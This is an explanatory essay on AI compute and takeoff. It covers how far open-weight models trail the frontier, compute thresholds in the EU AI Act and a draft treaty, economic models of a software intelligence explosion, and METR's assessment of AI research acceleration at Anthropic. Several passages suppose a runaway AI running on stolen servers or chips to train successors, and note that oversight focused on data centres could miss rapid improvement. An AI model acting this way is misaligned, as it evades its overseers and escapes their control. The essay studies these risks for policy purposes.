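R1 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Two years after GPT-4, R1 scored far higher with a fifth of the compute. That is roughly in line with what the access effect predicts, or somewhat better than it.

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. That is harder to explain by falling compute requirements alone, since at a threefold drop per year, an elevenfold saving should have taken more than two years. Part of the discrepancy may be error, because Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The rest is probably because a follower knows which of the leader's approaches worked and can train its own model on a stronger model's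 answers, a practice known as distillation.

This looks more like the world Hanson described in 2008, where discoveries leak to competitors, than the one Yudkowsky expected. It is much weaker evidence that creating a leading model is cheap, because the developers of every model in the table that caught up had an earlier model to follow.

### How long the lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, has the newest measurement. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a public proprietary model first matched its score to when the open-weight model became available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No stronger open model had come out by the time of writing, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release,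 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own.

The gap has been a matter of months throughout, with no clear trend. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real lead longer.

Other tests also suggest a longer lead. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of questions and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's own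 paper had put the gap at three to six months. It adds that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

In hacking, where a delay matters most for defenders, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier measurements. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months.

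Half a year is a short time to prepare for a dangerous ability, and a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Creating GLM-5.3 was expensive, but an attacker who downloads it does not need to repeat that spending.

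The concentration-first argument is consistent with this example if it is only about who creates the most capable system, but it fails as a general reassurance about harm. Open weights also change the starting point of the acquisition argument. An AI project with very little money can begin with a model that is a few months old, and a smaller model that fits on a home graphics card is typically less than a year behind the frontier.

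### Whether better algorithms favour large owners

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the algorithmic progress they traced came from innovations that save more computing power as training runs get larger. This suggests that improvements in algorithms don't help everybody equally, although Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that they do.

To see how this changes the two effects, suppose a new method makes no difference to a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the factor by which it multiplies effective compute grows tenfold each time the run gets 10,000 times larger. It makes a run of 10²² FLOP ten times as effective and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a hundred times as effective. A university that can afford 10²² FLOP now gets what used to take 10²³, and a large company that can afford 10²⁶ gets what used to take 10²⁸. Even though both learn of the method at the same time, the company goes from having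 10,000 times the university's effective compute to having 100,000 times as much.

The university would also have had trouble discovering the method, because a test run of 10¹⁸ FLOP would have shown no benefit. Owners of large amounts of compute can test ideas near the scale at which they will use them, but a lack of compute for experiments may hold back everyone else.

The results from DeepSeek and Moonshot limit this argument. Both companies trained models with a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of what Grok 4 used, and still got very good results with modern methods. If only the largest owners of computing power could benefit from scale, those models should have fallen much further behind. The evidence is consistent with a compute requirement that excludes universities and hobbyists but not a company with a few thousand good chips.

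### Training across many sites

Perhaps many small owners could pool their chips, but moving data between the chips fast enough is difficult. In ordinary training, each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how every parameter in the model should change. The chips then average their results, update the model and start the next step. They do this many thousands of times, exchanging billions of numbers each time, which is why developers put the chips in one building with very fast cables.

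DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets the chips exchange data much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters over those steps. The sites average these changes, apply the result to a shared model and start the next round from that model. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged results once every 500 steps and matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

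The American start-up Prime Intellect scaled the method up in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. As many as 14 groups of eight H100s took part at once, on three continents. They exchanged results only every 100 steps and shrank each number from 32 bits to 8, which cut traffic 400-fold. Each group still sent about 10 gigabytes at every exchange, or one byte per parameter, which an ordinary data-centre internet connection can handle.

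A standard rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. INTELLECT-1 read a trillion tokens, so its total was

6 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 10¹² tokens = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is less than a ten-thousandth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total and slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

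For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, Prime Intellect divided the work differently. It took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Scattered machines ran the attempts and sent back text, while a central group of chips updated the model. This method works very well over slow connections, but someone must already have trained the original model. For INTELLECT-3, later that year, the company went back to a single cluster of 512 chips.

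None of these methods reduces the amount of computation a training run needs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that takes 700 million chip-hours in a Memphis data center would probably take more in ten thousand basements, where more chip time would be wasted. A runaway AI spread across stolen computers could in principle train a successor this way, but it would first have to steal an enormous number of good chips.

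The companies that already own those chips can use the same techniques. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep enlarging their training runs until 2030. It estimated that single campuses drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It also considered runs that link several regions, assuming one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the existing supply. One company would control such a run even though the hardware was spread out, so the concentration-first argument is better stated in terms of control than location.

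### What compute thresholds assume

Governments that want to monitor dangerous AI projects need to identify them beforehand, and training compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before they start. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act doesn't forbid such models, but it requires their developers to test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

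The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed much lower limits in a 2025 draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

Under the same assumptions about utilisation and rent, a run at the European threshold costs about $14 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which fits this figure fairly well, since Epoch AI estimates that the model's training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run at the treaty's upper limit would cost about $1.4 million, and one at its lower limit about $14,000.

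Both thresholds are based on the assumption that danger rises with training compute, and which models they cover depends heavily on where they are set. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴. Both are below the European threshold, though they score well above GPT-4, which is over it. The treaty's lower threshold would have banned both. The European Commission can designate smaller models as risky, but the European rule doesn't cover them automatically.

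A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies over time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) describes a site that could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a day. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep it focused on the few largest spenders, who according to Pilz and colleagues will encounter new dangers first. It would also miss more of the developers who reach the same capabilities later with less compute.

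The treaty's low limits would also become less effective if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, as in the estimates Byrnes cites, then in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The institute's draft therefore restricts research into more efficient algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Such research is far harder to detect from outside than a data centre.

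Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be the hardest case. He guesses that training it would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 500 times below the European threshold and just inside the range the treaty would supervise. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered, would finish the run in about five weeks at 40% utilisation.

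## Models of takeoff on a fixed stock of chips

A company that finds a more efficient algorithm can use it on the chips it already has. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to run an equally capable AI researcher. A data centre that ran a million AI researchers can now run two million, and the larger workforce can look for the next method. If each round of this cycle takes less time than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

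Software here means everything apart from hardware, including a model's design, training methods and data, and the tools engineers give the finished model. Better software may let the same chips run more copies of the model, or make each copy smarter or faster.

Carl Shulman described much the same cycle in 2008. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of economists and AI researchers used data on recent AI research to estimate how strong the cycle is.

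### The returns condition

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with a single AI that can do every part of AI research and writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make it efficient enough for the same hardware to run two copies, so the first doubling takes two months.

The speed of later doublings depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. If the second doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the third takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

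Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The copies finish the second in a month and a half and the third in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, meaning that progress keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

The dividing line is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which counts how many times software doubles whenever the total research behind it doubles. The time each doubling takes is then the time of the previous one multiplied by

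2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of 41, 55 and 74 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. At r = 3 each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the times fall from 30 days to 19, then 12, then less than 8.

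r resembles Yudkowsky's k, but researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The best data come from computer vision, where the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI found that each doubling of research in this field produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch's estimates for other kinds of program and add a rough one of their own for algorithms in general.

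| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure comes from dividing the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. It is much less reliable than the others.

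All these estimates count only efficiency. New abilities and better use of finished models could each raise r by up to a factor of two, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4. However, researchers had more computing power every year over the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have depended on it, so they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. That range allows both outcomes, and it depends more on judgement than measurement, because the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1.

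Training time is another possible obstacle, since a leading model takes months to train. But if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model more powerful. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### How large the speed-up might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds experiments and a physical limit. Let S be the level of software, L the amount of AI research labour and K the computing power available for experiments. Software then improves at the rate

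dS/dt = c × (L^α × K^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. The exponent λ is below one because people or AIs who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

K stays fixed, but labour rises in proportion to S because better software supports more AI researchers on the same chips. Software therefore grows at a rate proportional to S^(αλ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if αλ is greater than β, so in this model r = αλ/β.

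Davidson and Houlden's middle values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which make r equal to 1.2. They start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and raise it to about 4 to allow for new abilities and better use of finished models. They then lower it because the stock of chips no longer grows and the easiest improvements run out. At 1.2, progress barely accelerates, since each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before.

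Most of the speed in the middle case therefore comes from the first jump, when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each as able as the person but thinking 30 times faster. The extra researchers multiply the pace by only 2.8, because their work overlaps, and the extra thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5. Together, the two effects make research about 15 times faster. Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious middle estimate of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

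The distance to the physical limit is the most speculative part. If a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ to train, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need 10,000 times less compute. Davidson and Houlden guess that AI could then become at least another 10,000 times more efficient, and perhaps ten billion times, with better data and learning methods that no brain could use. Cannell, who does not expect a huge improvement in software, would presumably put the limit much closer.

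The model was run many times with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges. The table gives the chance that software alone would bring a given number of years of AI progress, at the recent pace, within a year or within four months.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

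GPT-2, which could hardly hold a conversation, came out three years before the first ChatGPT. Repeating that progress in one year would be a huge change, but still far slower than the takeoff over days in Yudkowsky's scenario. The percentages can be no more reliable than the guesses behind them, and they depend on the assumption that nobody pauses the research to check whether it is safe.

### The compute objection

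In Davidson and Houlden's equation, labour can substitute for experiments without limit. With α = 0.5, a hundred times the labour always brings ten times the research input, even if the number of chips never changes. Critics doubt this because AI researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they test it, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

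Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is the pace of research, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a shortage of either slows research. If it is above one, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

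If a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, then F = 1. If labour then grows without limit while K stays at 1, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so unlimited labour only doubles output. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
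|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's model corresponds to the bottom row. Epoch AI raised the objection by citing a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital, or a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, it could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now without more chips. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, also by Davidson, puts economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies maximum speed-ups of about 2 to 100 times.

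New ideas would meanwhile keep getting harder to find. Once extra labour stopped speeding up research, each doubling of software would take longer than the last, and the explosion would die out.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson wrote the note to argue against this objection. He points out that the factory data come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two. A software explosion would increase labour by a factor of thousands or millions. This is a very good reason to distrust the ceilings in the table, but it doesn't show whether the true ceilings are higher or lower.

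Some of Davidson's other replies suggest a higher ceiling. Businesses can more easily replace machines with workers over long periods, because they have time to reorganise. Reorganising might take people decades, but AI researchers who think very fast could do it in weeks. The factory data also cover the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every colleague were as good as the company's best.

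His most important reply is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, which the objection treats as fixed, would then grow as the software improves.

A critic could answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these need more compute as the leading models grow. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is fairly strong evidence against a hard limit, although the number of researchers also grew quickly and may have hidden a weaker limit.

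Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code. He adds that it would be enough for one route to better AI to avoid the limit, such as better tools for existing models. But nobody has seen research with unlimited labour, so the argument about ceilings rests mostly on intuition.

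Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so he expects a shortage of compute to matter only late. The table suggests a somewhat earlier effect, since with a thousand times the labour, research is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will match the gains from a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

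### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies instead of using estimates from factories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years between 2014 and 2024 in which each company existed. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year.

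When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace researchers with chips will buy more chips per researcher. How strongly it reacts reveals the elasticity σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. If wages rise by 1% relative to compute, then, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee. That makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

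The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It divides a company's research compute by the compute used to train its models, so a company whose training runs grow tenfold needs ten times the research compute to run the same number of experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

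The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the leading training run becomes a hundred times larger, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the leading run's size costs ten times more.

Whether compute appears to substitute for labor depends on how compute is measured. As the price of compute fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that it easily substitutes for labor. But when compute is measured in frontier experiments, its price rose faster than wages, and the same companies kept buying it. Buyers who don't switch away from an increasingly expensive input probably can't replace it, so by this measure the same purchases suggest that compute and labor are strong complements.

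The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but they acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. The baseline estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call the two results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

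The choice between the versions matters because a software explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above one. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is below one, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. They consider this unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The answer depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI correctly predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which favours the baseline. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations do little at small scale, which favours the frontier version.

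### New models in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a production function. They follow the cycle once around and multiply three numbers:

return to research × research gained per point of ability × ability gained from better algorithms

Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than one. The numbers are the return to research, the gain in research productivity from each extra point of ability, and the rise in ability with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with Epoch AI's ability score. They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate the third at 6.5 from data on training compute and scores. Each extra point of ability therefore has to raise the productivity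 of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Recent progress seems to fall short of this. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

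The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which overall software efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research inputs only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. A recent surge in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

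An acceleration could also end soon after it begins. Suppose training has two parts, each of which takes half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing power, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but hardly any more after a few thousand dollars of spending.

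Most models of this kind assume that enough mediocre researchers equal one great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects this assumption and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

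Tadepalli calculates the return, r, separately for efficiency and capability. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86, so the return for efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, based on METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from plausible ranges.

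Tadepalli points out that this figure depends on how wide the ranges are, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also uses chips only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments never slows them down. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is right, an explosion might not happen even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review this evidence for policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as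 fast as at the start.

This calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are probably approaching that point. They want governments to require AI companies to report how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell which model is most accurate.

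### How large a fixed stock can be

A fixed stock of chips can still be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of about 20 million top human researchers if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

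The first expert-level systems may need much more computing power to run. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that an AI must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency improvements would increase that number without new chips.

A company could also run more experiments without buying hardware. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so moving that half to research would roughly double the compute available to researchers. The highest possible pace in the production function is proportional to K, so with ρ = −0.2, doubling K would raise it from 32 to 64 times the original pace.

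These models weaken the argument that computing power and wealth must be concentrated first, but only for the stage of rapid improvement. Most of them start with an AI that can already do all AI research, and they don't show how anyone could create it without a leading company's chips. Once such a system exists, its developer may not need any more chips, so a government that watched only for new data centres could miss the rapid improvement entirely.

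### An actor with few chips

Suppose an actor with only a thousandth of a leading company's chips, such as a start-up, a university or an AI on stolen servers, obtains a copy of an AI that can do all AI research. The actor can run a thousandth as many AI researchers as the company, with a thousandth of the total compute for experiments.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates if αλ is greater than β, regardless of the number of chips. A small actor's progress could therefore accelerate too, but it would be very slow. If λ is 0.6, an actor with a thousandth of the company's research input makes progress about 63 times (1,000^0.6) more slowly. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would reduce the company's doubling time to about 11 days. The small actor's doubling time would be about two years. The small actor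 would gain much more from getting more chips than from waiting, since ten times the chips would make its research about four times faster.

If compute limits research, the small actor does even worse. With ρ = −0.2, the highest possible pace is 32 × K. At K = 0.001, that is 0.032, so even with unlimited AI researchers the small actor would reach only about 3% of the pace the large company had before it automated anything.

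AI researchers' guesses are more favourable to small actors. Davidson and Houlden report that *AI 2027* asked researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their compute, and they expected to progress 40% more slowly. If two further tenfold cuts had the same effect, research with a thousandth of the compute would proceed at about a fifth of the original pace. But the question was about each researcher's own progress, whereas an AI with fewer chips also has fewer copies of itself to do the research.

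Algorithms that help only in large training runs are a separate problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase ability only until A reaches T, after which ability stays at T². An actor with one-thousandth of the training compute would therefore have one-millionth of the maximum ability.

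The historical evidence is less extreme but supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli interprets Gundlach and colleagues' experiments as showing that the gains that did not depend on scale made training only about 2.6 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If efficiency improved only that fast, Tadepalli's return for efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, far too low for an explosion. A large company whose training runs had stopped growing might face the same difficulty, although it could still use every method that works at the size its runs had reached.

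AI companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work with more chips. This may be why people have found few good methods for small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed amount of compute might direct its research towards methods that suit that amount. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be an extreme example of such a method. An AI on a few stolen chips would have to find it with few experiments, while a large company could run thousands of times as many.

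## Measured acceleration of AI research at Anthropic

Most of the numbers in the growth models come from public data, because AI companies rarely let outsiders see how their research is going. In 2026 Anthropic let staff from the evaluator METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, have a clear goal and a checkable result.

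### What METR examined

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

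The main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ability score. METR included unreleased models, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. By this measure, the ability of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two but said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

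Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would probably be the best available evidence on whether AI research will soon run short of chips.

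Outsiders also learn about an acceleration late. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Using the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

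### Why code is a poor measure of research

In June 2026, Anthropic published some internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's software in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. People also take on jobs they would otherwise have left undone when code takes less effort to write. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Such work is valuable, but it does not necessarily make the next model more capable. A researcher who can set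 up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for chips to run it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if each line of the extra code is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if code and all other work count equally in a formula like Davidson and Houlden's, producing eight times as much code with no change in the other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his estimate.

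Employees give higher figures for their own speed-up. The fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls put their speed-up at about twelvefold on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and it is about people's own work rather than how fast the models improve.

Claude has improved most at tasks where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

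Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful lead, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The comparison with researchers favours Claude, since it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments.

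### Can better judgement replace compute?

A researcher with good judgement gets more out of each experiment. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, calls it a multiplier on compute efficiency. Good judgement is difficult to measure by asking for opinions. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimated that human researchers would agree with its preferred answers only 77% of the time.

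Favaro and Clark's comparison of next steps suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show how much compute better choices save. The 52-fold speed-up doesn't show this either, because Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance.

Better judgement could speed up research even if the number of chips limited its pace. An AI that needed half as many experiments as the best human researchers to make the same discoveries could make them twice as fast with the same chips.

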